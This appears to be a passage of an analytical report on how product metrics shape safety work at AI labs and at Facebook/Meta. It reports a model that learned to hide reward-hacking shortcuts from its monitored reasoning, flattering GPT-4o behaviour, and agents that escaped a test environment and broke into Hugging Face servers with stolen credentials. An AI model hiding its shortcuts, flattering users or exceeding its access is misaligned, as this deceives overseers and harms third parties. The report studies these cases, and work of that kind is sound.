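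Silent shortcuts may have roughly quadrupled during training, yet a developer who looked only at the reasoning, the most convenient measure, would have concluded that the training had removed most of the problem. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the true number rose in line with the suspicious features, the model would take 126 by the end, about 46 of them silently.

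In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This makes it likely that the penalty caused the silence. It was a small run, however, and not part of any model that Google released, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. The mistake itself doesn't seem to be unusual. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes at least two similar accidents at Anthropic, one of which affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.)

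This case is relevant because a company can put its staff under the same kind of pressure, although nobody at Google was trying to please customers. If managers reward a team for reducing the number of reported faults, the team can repair the faults or make them harder to find, and either will look like progress. Google could tell the difference because it could compare the reasoning with the solutions themselves. A company that judges its alignment team by complaints would similarly need a way to find faults that doesn't depend on complaints.

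### When product measures help

These cases suggest that product measures help catch failures that users can see and dislike, but mislead when users like the failure or can't see it. Product measures usually help catch a faked software repair, at least after the program breaks, but they don't help catch mild flattery or a sales report that is missing without warning.

Users can penalise a fault in one setting and miss or reward it in another. The flattery in GPT-4o pleased people in the trial and then annoyed the public. Other users may miss an omission that an accountant would spot at once. So a company can't decide just once which faults users will penalise. It has to keep asking who is rating the model, what they can check, and whether the fault harms them or someone else.

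A handful of cases can't show how often product measures mislead. Companies rarely publish a post-mortem when ordinary user figures reveal a fault before launch, so the measures' successes are probably undercounted. Faults nobody has noticed are also missing, which biases the record the other way. Part of the rule is true almost by definition, since users can't react to something they don't know about. The cases do show that the problem has occurred in practice, at companies with large testing programmes and a strong interest in avoiding it.

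The cases also provide more evidence about models than about the people who build them. OpenAI explained how it judged the GPT-4o update, but not how it judged the staff who trained it or the testers who had doubts. The claim that a misleading measure misdirects a team still depends mostly on incentive theory. A company could test product scores more directly by giving paid testers versions of a model with known faults, some obvious and some hidden or flattering, and seeing which faults lower the scores.

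## How AI labs have reorganised their safety teams, and what staff say

Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that dealt with the long-term consequences of AI and put its other safety teams under an executive who also runs research. Outsiders know about this mainly from memos, resignation posts and news reports, which are much clearer about who lost a job or title than about which experiments stopped.

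### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to 2026

Superalignment, the first of the three teams, did almost entirely long-horizon research. OpenAI announced it in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Its task was to find ways "to steer and control AI systems much smarter than us" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). ChatGPT's users could not have noticed whether it was succeeding.

Most of the dates below come from The Next Web. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

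| Date | What changed | What happened to the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who ran it together, had left |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness closed | Miles Brundage resigned |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist" and resigned in July |
| July 2026 | OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, left |

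In the first two cases the leaders left at about the time the team closed, so it is hard to tell cause from effect. A leader may resign because the company has lost interest in the work, or a small team may fall apart because its leader resigned for another reason.

A few weeks after Superalignment ended, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, would help lead the committee, and that it would make recommendations on critical safety decisions across the company's projects. Such a committee can advise on a launch but doesn't run experiments, so it could replace only part of what OpenAI had lost with Superalignment. Altman was also responsible for the launches the committee would advise on.

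According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. When OpenAI closed the team, it moved all seven employees to other teams. Because the team's job was to promote the mission, closing it may have ended very little research into how to supervise a system cleverer than its supervisors. The Next Web and Gizmodo both describe the team as Superalignment's successor, a misreading that its name encourages.

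The departures included people who worked on product alignment as well as distant risks. Gizmodo's list includes Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, a subject that had already embarrassed the company in public. She left about a year after Brundage.

### The July 2026 merger

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the merger in a memo to staff. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, until then vice president of research and head of alignment. Zeff, who saw the memo for Wired, quotes Chen's explanation: "we are training models at a much faster cadence". Chen wrote that release cycles had shortened as a result, and that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever.

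Delays also matter more when cycles are shorter. A two-week safety check takes up about 8% of a six-month cycle and a third of a six-week one. The more a company speeds up, the more reason it has to shorten the check or to do the work earlier, while the model is still in training. Chen says he wants safety staff involved earlier, which could well be an improvement. But outsiders couldn't tell from the organisation chart whether the company had moved the check or just cut it.

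Glaese's background counts somewhat in the merger's favour, because the safety teams now report to someone who ran alignment work rather than to a product manager. She is also responsible for research, so she would have reasons to take either side in an argument about a launch date. In the parts of the memo and later statement that Zeff quotes, Chen doesn't explain how OpenAI would appraise the safety staff, or whether those staff could hold back a release.

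The change may also have been smaller than the headlines suggested. According to The Next Web, it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead, so the teams Heidecke ran were probably already not very independent. His own work included model alignment, rule-based rewards for training and tests for dangerous capabilities, so he was already both improving models and looking for their faults.

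OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same week. Zeff reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. OpenAI had therefore found a problem, disclosed it and released the model anyway. That may have been reasonable, since "concerning" can describe problems of widely varying severity, but it shows that a company can be fairly good at finding faults without treating them as reasons to delay a release.

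Gizmodo mocks how often OpenAI loses its safety leaders, but concedes there is no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to release products faster. Its more generous explanation is that the industry is immature and still working out where safety checks belong in the process.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shut the team down at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarises that report and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who told Constantin's publication, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

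The Financial Times and OpenAI both say that senior people are taking charge of separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity. The Financial Times reports that these people sit within existing teams, and that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sells shares to the public. OpenAI says that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost their job in the reorganisation.

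The remaining dispute is mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. The distinction matters because some dangers span more than one subject. For example, a model might use its hacking skills to obtain biological data that its developers had deliberately kept from it. Constantin objected in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI says Jain does, though she also has to manage the rest of the company's safety work. Engadget noted that as recently as July, OpenAI had a separate Head of Preparedness, hired earlier in the year to deal with severe risks.

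Dividing the team doesn't necessarily change who advises on launches. OpenAI had previously consolidated its safety governance under a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which could still receive results from several teams instead of one.

Constantin puts a lot of weight on the timing. In July OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents needed information for a task and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Splitting up the catastrophic-risk team a few weeks later looks bad, but OpenAI may have done it because the accident had shown that its old arrangements didn't work. We can't determine the reason from the dates alone.

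### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic hired some of the best-known people who left OpenAI, including Leike and John Schulman, who both joined in 2024. Schulman, who had been at OpenAI for almost nine years, said he wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work (Fortune, 2024). He added that he was confident his old teams would thrive without him.

Neither of them can have been looking for a company that keeps alignment researchers away from the product, since Anthropic's alignment team helps train Claude as well as test it. Anthropic would have been an odd choice for Leike if he had mainly objected to embedding. He had complained about OpenAI's priorities, and he presumably expected Anthropic's to be better.

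Working close to training has some clear benefits for alignment researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Google accidentally penalised a model's reasoning during training, and Anthropic made similar training errors. A team that received only the finished model would have had little chance of tracing omissions in its reasoning to a misdirected penalty. However, alignment researchers at both companies were already working close to training when these errors happened, so doing so evidently doesn't prevent them.

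Product work may leave researchers at Google DeepMind less time to publish. But the decline in publishing that Strauss and colleagues found covers research of all kinds, and it could have happened even if researchers were doing more safety work on Gemini that nobody outside Google can read.

### Computing power and release dates

Some safety researchers at AI companies are more hopeful than the list of closures would suggest. They argue that losing time hurts a lab more than losing any other resource. A lab that loses 5% of its chips can cancel the least promising 5% of its experiments and hardly notice, but if everything takes 5% longer, its best work is delayed too. Model developers therefore resent a safety review that delays a launch much more than a safety team that uses a lot of computing power, particularly if the team works without bothering them.

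This leaves room for a bargain. The company spends relatively little on chips and salaries for safety researchers and gets some good publicity, and the researchers get far more resources than a university could offer. On this view, researchers needn't persuade themselves that their employer is behaving well. They can disagree with it openly and still do good work there, though those who find themselves drifting towards their colleagues' opinions would do better to leave.

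Sceptics reply that a safety team that never delays anything is mainly useful as public relations. They also doubt that the company will deliver the resources it promises once the amounts become large. Their best example is OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured. Even researchers who defend working at the labs regard that promise as broken. They argue that OpenAI harmed itself by breaking it, because the bad publicity outweighed whatever the promise had gained, and that it should have promised less and delivered it.

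Both sides accept that companies are more willing to give up chips than to delay a release. If they are right, long-horizon research has better prospects than the authority to stop a release, because a lab could fund research on future systems generously for years without ever letting the results postpone a launch. The argument also suggests that such research is better protected in a separate team, because product groups are less likely to borrow researchers they rarely see.

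Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) says that OpenAI delayed a model release over safety concerns. If staff in the merged organisation raised those concerns and persuaded OpenAI to delay the release, that would be good evidence for Chen's case. It would be weaker evidence if OpenAI was mostly reacting to the outcry over Hugging Face.

### What people said when they left

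Leike's resignation in May 2024 is the most quoted, because of his remark, reported by Goldman and Kahn, that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". His statement that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" is more informative, because it makes it unlikely that he left over a single launch or a personal quarrel. As co-leader of Superalignment, he was well placed to know what his team had asked for and received, but he had less reason to know how carefully other groups were testing ChatGPT.

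Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. He didn't think the people who left had coordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up". Losing nearly half of a group is stronger evidence of a narrowing agenda than a change of reporting line, because it leaves fewer people to do the research. But this is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whom he counted. OpenAI also had high turnover in general.

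According to a 2024 article in Lawfare, such departures are themselves evidence that OpenAI had given up on supporting safety work. OpenAI had the best AI systems to study, excellent colleagues and a lot of money, and it was a good place from which to raise the alarm, so someone who sincerely believed AI to be deadly would, on this argument, not have left otherwise.

Leike gave up much less than this argument requires, because he moved to Anthropic, which also builds leading models. His move is good evidence that he expected to do better work there, but he could have expected that even if OpenAI still supported a fair amount of safety research. People also leave because they are exhausted, or because they have lost a dispute they might have won a year later.

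David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 over its launches more than its research. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in the Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted rigour closer to that of a nuclear power plant. He also gave an interview to Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

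His main argument was against trial and error, in which OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), citing TechCrunch, quotes his objection that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that their scale grows as the systems become more capable. The flattering version of GPT-4o is close to the best case for trial and error, because OpenAI could withdraw it within days. The attack on Hugging Face, which Robinson also mentions, is a worse case, because it harmed a company that had not agreed to take part.

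Robinson saw 12 launches up close, so he is a strong witness on how much time they left for safety. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The two statements don't really conflict, because safeguards can improve every year and still fall further behind the models.

The staff who speak publicly are not a random sample. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, 80 of them content, and five of the other 20 resign and explain why. The public hears five complaints and hardly anything from the other 95. Public accounts can also understate discontent, because people who stay have salaries, and often shares, that give them a reason to keep their criticism private, particularly before a stock market listing.

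People also leave for reasons other than protest. OpenAI's chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer left in the same period as its heads of safety and ethics. A source told Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* that people saw the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. The remark is anonymous and covers a whole group of executives, so it is weak evidence about any one of them, but it suggests the company may have wanted some of them to go.

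Some changes have gone the other way. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where he will contribute to the Safety and Security Committee. He knows the field's hardest problems well and presumably thinks the committee can achieve something. But his role is oversight, and his appointment doesn't restore a research team.

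### The dismissals of October 2026

The week Robinson's essay appeared, news spread that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company first said that they had mishandled sensitive information. The three responded on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and each added a short account on social media.

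Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him orally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

Wang, a programme manager, says the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she was given the access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the matter within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable. He says he removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept board members and senior executives informed. He believes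 OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI denies this. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It has not published the specific violations.

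Much depends on whether OpenAI's rules were already "clear". Korbak and colleagues say that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing its policies during it. If so, an employee could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule that the company wrote later. If the rules were already clear, working on safety wouldn't excuse breaking them. Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be largely true, because a company can object to what an employee told an evaluator without objecting to the evaluation. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, and both sides have reputations to protect.

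The letter is surprisingly favourable about working at OpenAI before the dismissals. Its signatories say that until that week they could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that OpenAI encouraged them to draw on outside experts. They count the Hugging Face investigation among their proudest achievements. People whom a company has just dismissed have little reason to flatter it, though the signatories may have wanted to persuade colleagues who still worked there.

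This does not fit easily with a steady decline in OpenAI's safety culture from 2024. Robinson, writing in the same week, called that culture broken. The accounts may differ because Robinson dealt with launches, where safety work competes directly with the schedule, while Korbak and Balesni spent much of their time on research. If companies give researchers more freedom than they give reviewers, the two groups would describe the same employer in roughly these ways.

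Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could change what other researchers are willing to do. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". She and her co-signatories now have to rely on what former colleagues tell them, but the fear is plausible. Staff who don't know which conversations are allowed may have fewer of them to be safe, and some kinds of safety research depend on such conversations. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, and to keep its promise to give outside auditors access.

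### What happened to the research

The letter also shows that OpenAI continued long-horizon research that customers would hardly notice after the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams had gone. Wang helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni worked on alignment evaluations and on how misalignment arises. Korbak studied why the Astra models' reasoning had become harder to monitor.

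The product and long-horizon safety could also conflict directly over monitoring. If a new design made models faster or more capable but left less of their reasoning readable to supervisors, users would see only the improvement. Korbak and colleagues say that monitorability is already getting worse, and they want companies to avoid developments that reduce it further. In September The Information reported security concerns about a technique behind Astra. The three deny leaking the story and say it undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits. Under product metrics, a researcher who persuaded OpenAI to give up such a design would appear to have made the model worse.

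Evidence that OpenAI dropped particular projects is weaker. Ngo remembers two attempts at scalable oversight that stalled, but they may have stalled because they were poor ideas. The Financial Times account of resources moving towards ChatGPT wasn't specific to safety. OpenAI reassigned seven people when it disbanded Mission Alignment, but an outsider can't tell from that whether they kept working on the same questions.

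The record on computing power is more definite, since OpenAI made a specific promise to its Superalignment team and closed the team within about a year. But OpenAI's failure to keep that promise doesn't show how much computing power it devotes to safety research now. A lab could give less than 20% of its computing power to several scattered teams and still be giving them more than it gave safety research in 2024, because its total supply of chips has grown.

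Some former staff have described limits on publication, which are even harder to assess from outside. OpenAI continued to publish alignment research during the reorganisations, including the experiment on beneficial traits by Jagadeesh and colleagues, which came out in June 2026, a month before the merger. Alignment research of this kind would be expected to survive under product metrics, since the experiment seems to have improved the model's capability as well as its behaviour. In April the company had also started a fellowship for outside researchers to do independent safety work at the lab.

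The reorganisations show a loss of safety teams' standing more clearly than a loss of research. Safety leaders left repeatedly, and teams with their own names and leaders became parts of other groups. That matters even if every project survived, because a team's standing affects whether executives listen to it in the week before a launch.

Some of the research OpenAI lost has probably continued elsewhere. Leike and Schulman took their knowledge and interests to Anthropic, so the field may have lost less than OpenAI did. But if Anthropic finds a better way to supervise a powerful model, OpenAI will still need people who understand the method and have time to make it work on OpenAI's systems.

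## Trust-and-safety and ethics teams: internal documents and interviews

Outsiders know little about how AI labs argue over particular launches, but they know a good deal about how Facebook did. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave US regulators and Congress a large collection of internal documents, and lawsuits have since made many more public. Some record what happened when staff proposed a safety change that would leave the company with less user attention or less money.

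Trust-and-safety teams protect a platform's users from fraud, harassment and other abuse. They write the rules, remove whatever breaks them, and advise on features that abusers might exploit. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, calls much of this work "integrity". Ethics or "responsible AI" teams check whether a company's own systems are unfair, opaque or intrusive.

### Why the successes are hard to count

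Removals are the easiest thing to count. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 scam posts in a year and removes 90,000. The next year it receives 300,000 and removes 150,000. Removals have risen by two-thirds, but the number of scams left up has risen from 10,000 to 150,000. User reports have a similar problem. They fall when there are fewer scams, but also when the scams get more convincing or people stop bothering to report them.

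A better measure is prevalence, the share of all views that are of harmful content. If reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen views and find that 12 were of a scam, the estimate is 0.12%. This works only for harm that reviewers can recognise, and very rare harm requires an enormous sample. Even a real fall in prevalence may have little to do with the team's work, since the scammers might have moved to another platform.

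The usage a platform loses from a safety change is much easier to measure than the benefit. The platform can run an A/B test, making the change for a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else, and soon see how much less often they open the app. The benefit might be that a pensioner kept her savings, which the test can't record. Whoever decides on the change therefore has a precise figure for the lost usage but only a vague idea of the benefit.

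### Meaningful social interactions

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than they had before. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that the company responded that December with a plan to rank its News Feed by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). According to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation later included in the record of a House hearing (U.S. Congress, 2021), a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other.

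Under those weights, a recipe with 100 likes scores 100 points, while a post that starts a quarrel and gets 20 likes and 20 long comments scores 620. The formula doesn't measure whether the people commenting are enjoying themselves.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as serving users' "happiness and health", Gizmodo recounts, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook, which suggests the change wasn't simply a grab for attention. The company had also been alarmed by falling interaction, and the new measure rewarded interaction, so both motives gave it reason to make the change.

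Publishers soon noticed the effect. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, which depended on Facebook for readers, complained to Facebook that a divisive post about race was doing very well while his company's pieces on self-care and animals struggled. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, Facebook replied that its 2018 algorithm changes aimed to encourage conversation and that partisan division is much older than its ranking system. Both points are reasonable, but they don't answer the narrower complaint, which some of Facebook's own data scientists were also making, that the ranking rewarded posts for starting fights.

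### One proposal, from finding to decision

In April 2019, one of those data scientists proposed slowing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. He argued that harmful and false posts could go viral this way before Facebook caught them.

His colleagues then traced the problem to the ranking system, which gave extra weight to posts likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. When they reduced that weight for posts about politics and health, less false content spread. Facebook adopted the change in the spring of 2020.

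The integrity team wanted to extend the change to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, presented the idea to Zuckerberg. That April, she wrote to colleagues that he was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff" with MSI. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to the likelihood that users would comment on or share political content.

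Zuckerberg's condition had some basis, since chains of reshares also carry charity appeals and pictures of lost dogs. But it meant judging a proposal to correct the side effects of MSI, a ranking measure, by its effect on MSI. If quarrels raise MSI, a change that reduces quarrels will usually lower it, and more effective changes will look worse by that measure.

TIME, which also saw Haugen's documents, describes another meeting after which staff "deprioritized" a line of work because of Zuckerberg's feedback and moved to projects with a "clearer integrity impact". That may have been sensible management, but it is also what the multitask model predicts, since work with an obvious result displaces work whose result is harder to show.

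### Changes that shipped

Integrity staff won some of these arguments, usually by finding a version that had little effect on how much people used the product. In one experiment, Facebook asked users which posts were "bad for the world", trained a model to recognise such posts, and showed them lower in the feed. People saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version that demoted more posts but moved each one down less. Facebook approved this version, which left more of the bad posts in view but did not change how often people opened Facebook.

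From 2017, Facebook counted any emoji reaction as five likes. Its data scientists later confirmed that posts that drew many "angry" reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation or abuse. According to the *Washington Post*, as reported by Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook promoted such posts for three years, which worked against its moderators and integrity teams. Facebook lowered the weight of the "angry" reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and violent content, and they were as active as before.

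So for much of that time, safety and engagement probably didn't conflict. Staff close to the ranking system could show this because they could change the weight and see what happened. An outside team could have complained about angry posts for years without knowing that the five-point weight existed.

Other evidence also suggests that safety and product quality overlap in the long run. Facebook told a Senate hearing in April 2021 that it had no long-term interest in chasing short-term engagement. A senator then asked which metrics it used to set goals and measure product teams, and Meta (2023) sent its written answers 22 months after the hearing. A November 2020 document quoted in Fortune (2021) gives some support to the company's claim about its long-term interest. In it, young adults call Facebook "boring, misleading and negative", and an integrity team might have fixed the last two problems.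 But a two-week test won't detect young people slowly losing interest over several years.

### The end of Civic Integrity

Haugen had worked on Civic Integrity, the team responsible for election misinformation and other political harm. In the days after the November 2020 US presidential election, Facebook staff showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were going viral. He approved an emergency change that gave more weight to Facebook's internal quality scores for news publishers. Some employees wanted to keep it, but Facebook said it had always intended the change to be temporary.

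In December Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity and spread its members among other teams. Haugen later said she stopped trusting the company then to invest enough in keeping Facebook from being dangerous. Guy Rosen, who ran integrity work, replied that Facebook had moved the team into a larger central group so that methods developed for elections could help with other problems, such as health misinformation.

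OpenAI's division of its Preparedness team in 2026 led to a similar disagreement. Haugen also linked the end of Civic Integrity to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. But Facebook had relaxed several emergency measures after the election too, so it is hard to say what difference, if any, the team's absence made.

### A limit on what enforcement could cost

Facebook's integrity staff had to argue about each ranking change, but in advertising, Meta seems to have set a figure for how much it was willing to pay for safety. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025) drew on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta also estimated internally that its users saw 15 billion scam advertisements a day.

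According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. To see how demanding this is, let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, B the cost of banning an honest one, and L the cost of leaving a fraudster alone. Banning is worthwhile when:

p × L > (1 − p) × B

This is the same as p > B / (B + L). A threshold of 0.95 therefore makes sense only if B is 19 times L, meaning that wrongly banning one honest business is as bad as letting 19 fraudsters carry on. If the system gave each of 1,000 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent, Meta would ban none of them, although about 900 would be fraudsters.

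Meta's milder response was to charge suspected fraudsters more for their advertisements, which it described as a deterrent. Higher prices presumably drove some of them away, but Meta also earned more from each one who stayed. People who clicked on a scam advertisement were likely to see more of them, because the system chose advertisements based on what users had shown interest in.

According to the documents, managers also told the team responsible for vetting advertisers not to take action that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of 2025. At the rate Meta had projected for 2024, these advertisements would bring in about $8 billion in six months. If the limit was strict, the team could give up less than 2% of that revenue, however good it became at finding fraud.

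The 0.15% limit may not have been that strict. Executives also proposed cutting the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% in 2025 and 5.8% by 2027, a much larger reduction than 0.15%. These figures may be compatible because the next bidder can take a banned advertisement's space, so Meta loses only the difference in price.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the documents gave "a selective view". He said the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements, and that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. He added that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta did not give a corrected estimate. The drop in reports probably reflects some real improvement, but reports can also fall without a drop in scam advertisements.

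Any company has to decide how many honest customers it will inconvenience to catch a dishonest one. Unusually, the anti-fraud team here apparently had a limit on how much revenue its work could cost the company, including revenue from scams. A team under such a limit can work hard and report good results every quarter without ever addressing most of the fraud.

### Internal research in court

In March 2026 Meta lost two jury trials within two days. A New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million in a child safety case. A Los Angeles jury then found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health and awarded $6 million in damages, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*.

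The Los Angeles jurors saw one memo showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram's minimum age is 13. Anyone judging the product by retention would have considered this a good result. Zuckerberg testified that young users' safety had always been a priority. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes his argument that if people were having a bad experience, "why would they keep using the product?" This is the argument for a negative alignment tax, applied to social media. It works for users who leave when a product harms them, but the plaintiff argued that some can't leave.

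Another trial, brought by a group of states, began in Oakland in August. MLex (2026) reports that jurors saw documents that the states said showed only a small share of teenagers using Instagram's safety tools. In a 2023 chat, Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were removing critical information about teenagers' safety from material meant for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Mosseri defended Meta's commitment to transparency. The lawyers may have had ordinary legal reasons for the removals, but if the employees were right, research the company had paid for wasn't reaching the person best placed to act on it.

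Lawyers have a motive to be cautious with such research. Meta began hiring social scientists more than a decade ago to study how its services affected people, partly to show that it took the risks seriously. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) describes how their findings became evidence against the company. EPIC, a privacy group, says the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages. A company that had not studied whether its product hurt teenagers would have had fewer documents to hand over. Delaney and colleagues suspected that AI companies avoid some safety research for this reason, and after these verdicts at least one has probably considered doing so.

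Meta settled with the states in late August, subject to court approval and without admitting wrongdoing. The terms address the problem of research that stays inside the company. Tech Policy Press reports that an independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to a committee of state attorneys general. The settlement also creates a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online.

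Meta agreed to daily time limits that teenagers can't switch off, but Meta (2026) argues that such protections will work properly only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. Scientific American puts the base payment at about $12.7 billion over ten years, with another $5.3 billion if both rivals accept similar limits and match that amount. Meta has an obvious commercial interest in binding its competitors, but its argument is reasonable, because teenagers who reach the limit on one app may simply move to another.

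Everyone who made these documents public had a case to argue. Haugen chose what to copy, reporters chose what to print, and the states' lawyers picked exhibits that would persuade a jury, although a trial also gives the company a chance to produce its own documents. Safety changes that nobody opposed would have left fewer records and been less newsworthy, so the leaked documents are a poor guide to how often Facebook put engagement first. They are much better evidence of what the choice looked like when it arose, because staff wrote them to record a decision for colleagues who had been involved in it.

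### What ethics staff say about their work

Researchers have also interviewed ethics staff at many companies about how they manage to get work done, but could not check the answers against internal records. Three of these studies look closely at pressure from product metrics: *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019), *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023).

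| Study | Interviews | Who took part | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 | "Ethics owners" and outspoken staff at companies with over 1,000 employees and sizeable offices in California | Fieldwork at industry meetings, and documents |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | Responsible-AI staff from 19 organisations, 21 of them based in the US | A workshop with 13 small groups |
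| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly ethics staff at technology companies, plus four machine-learning workers with other jobs | About 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars |

The three agree that ethics staff rarely met open hostility. Colleagues said they would be happy to help, but then a launch date got in the way. One woman told Ali and colleagues that nobody had been antagonistic and that there was just "this pressure to get this thing out". Product managers controlled the time and money, so ethics staff had to persuade them to pay for work such as relabelling a faulty dataset. A director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

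Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked on responsible AI alone and 11 did it outside their official duties. Some had trouble explaining this work in their performance reviews. Those on product teams often had to describe their results in clicks, new users or the number of customers who left. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners that Metcalf and colleagues attended, people also discussed how to get some measure of ethics into the annual staff review.

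Reorganisations hurt staff without formal authority, who depend on knowing whom to ask and had to work that out again after each one. A doctoral student told Ali and colleagues that his team had three bosses during his three-month internship, and that he couldn't find out what others had already tried.

These samples can't show how common any of this is. The researchers found many participants through personal referrals, which tend to lead to people with similar experiences. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The interviews may therefore miss people with the most sensitive stories, as well as people with nothing to complain about. When the researchers approached ten product managers they knew personally, six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at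 their company. That sample is tiny, but the managers had no reason to exaggerate the neglect of ethics.

### Turning harms into product faults

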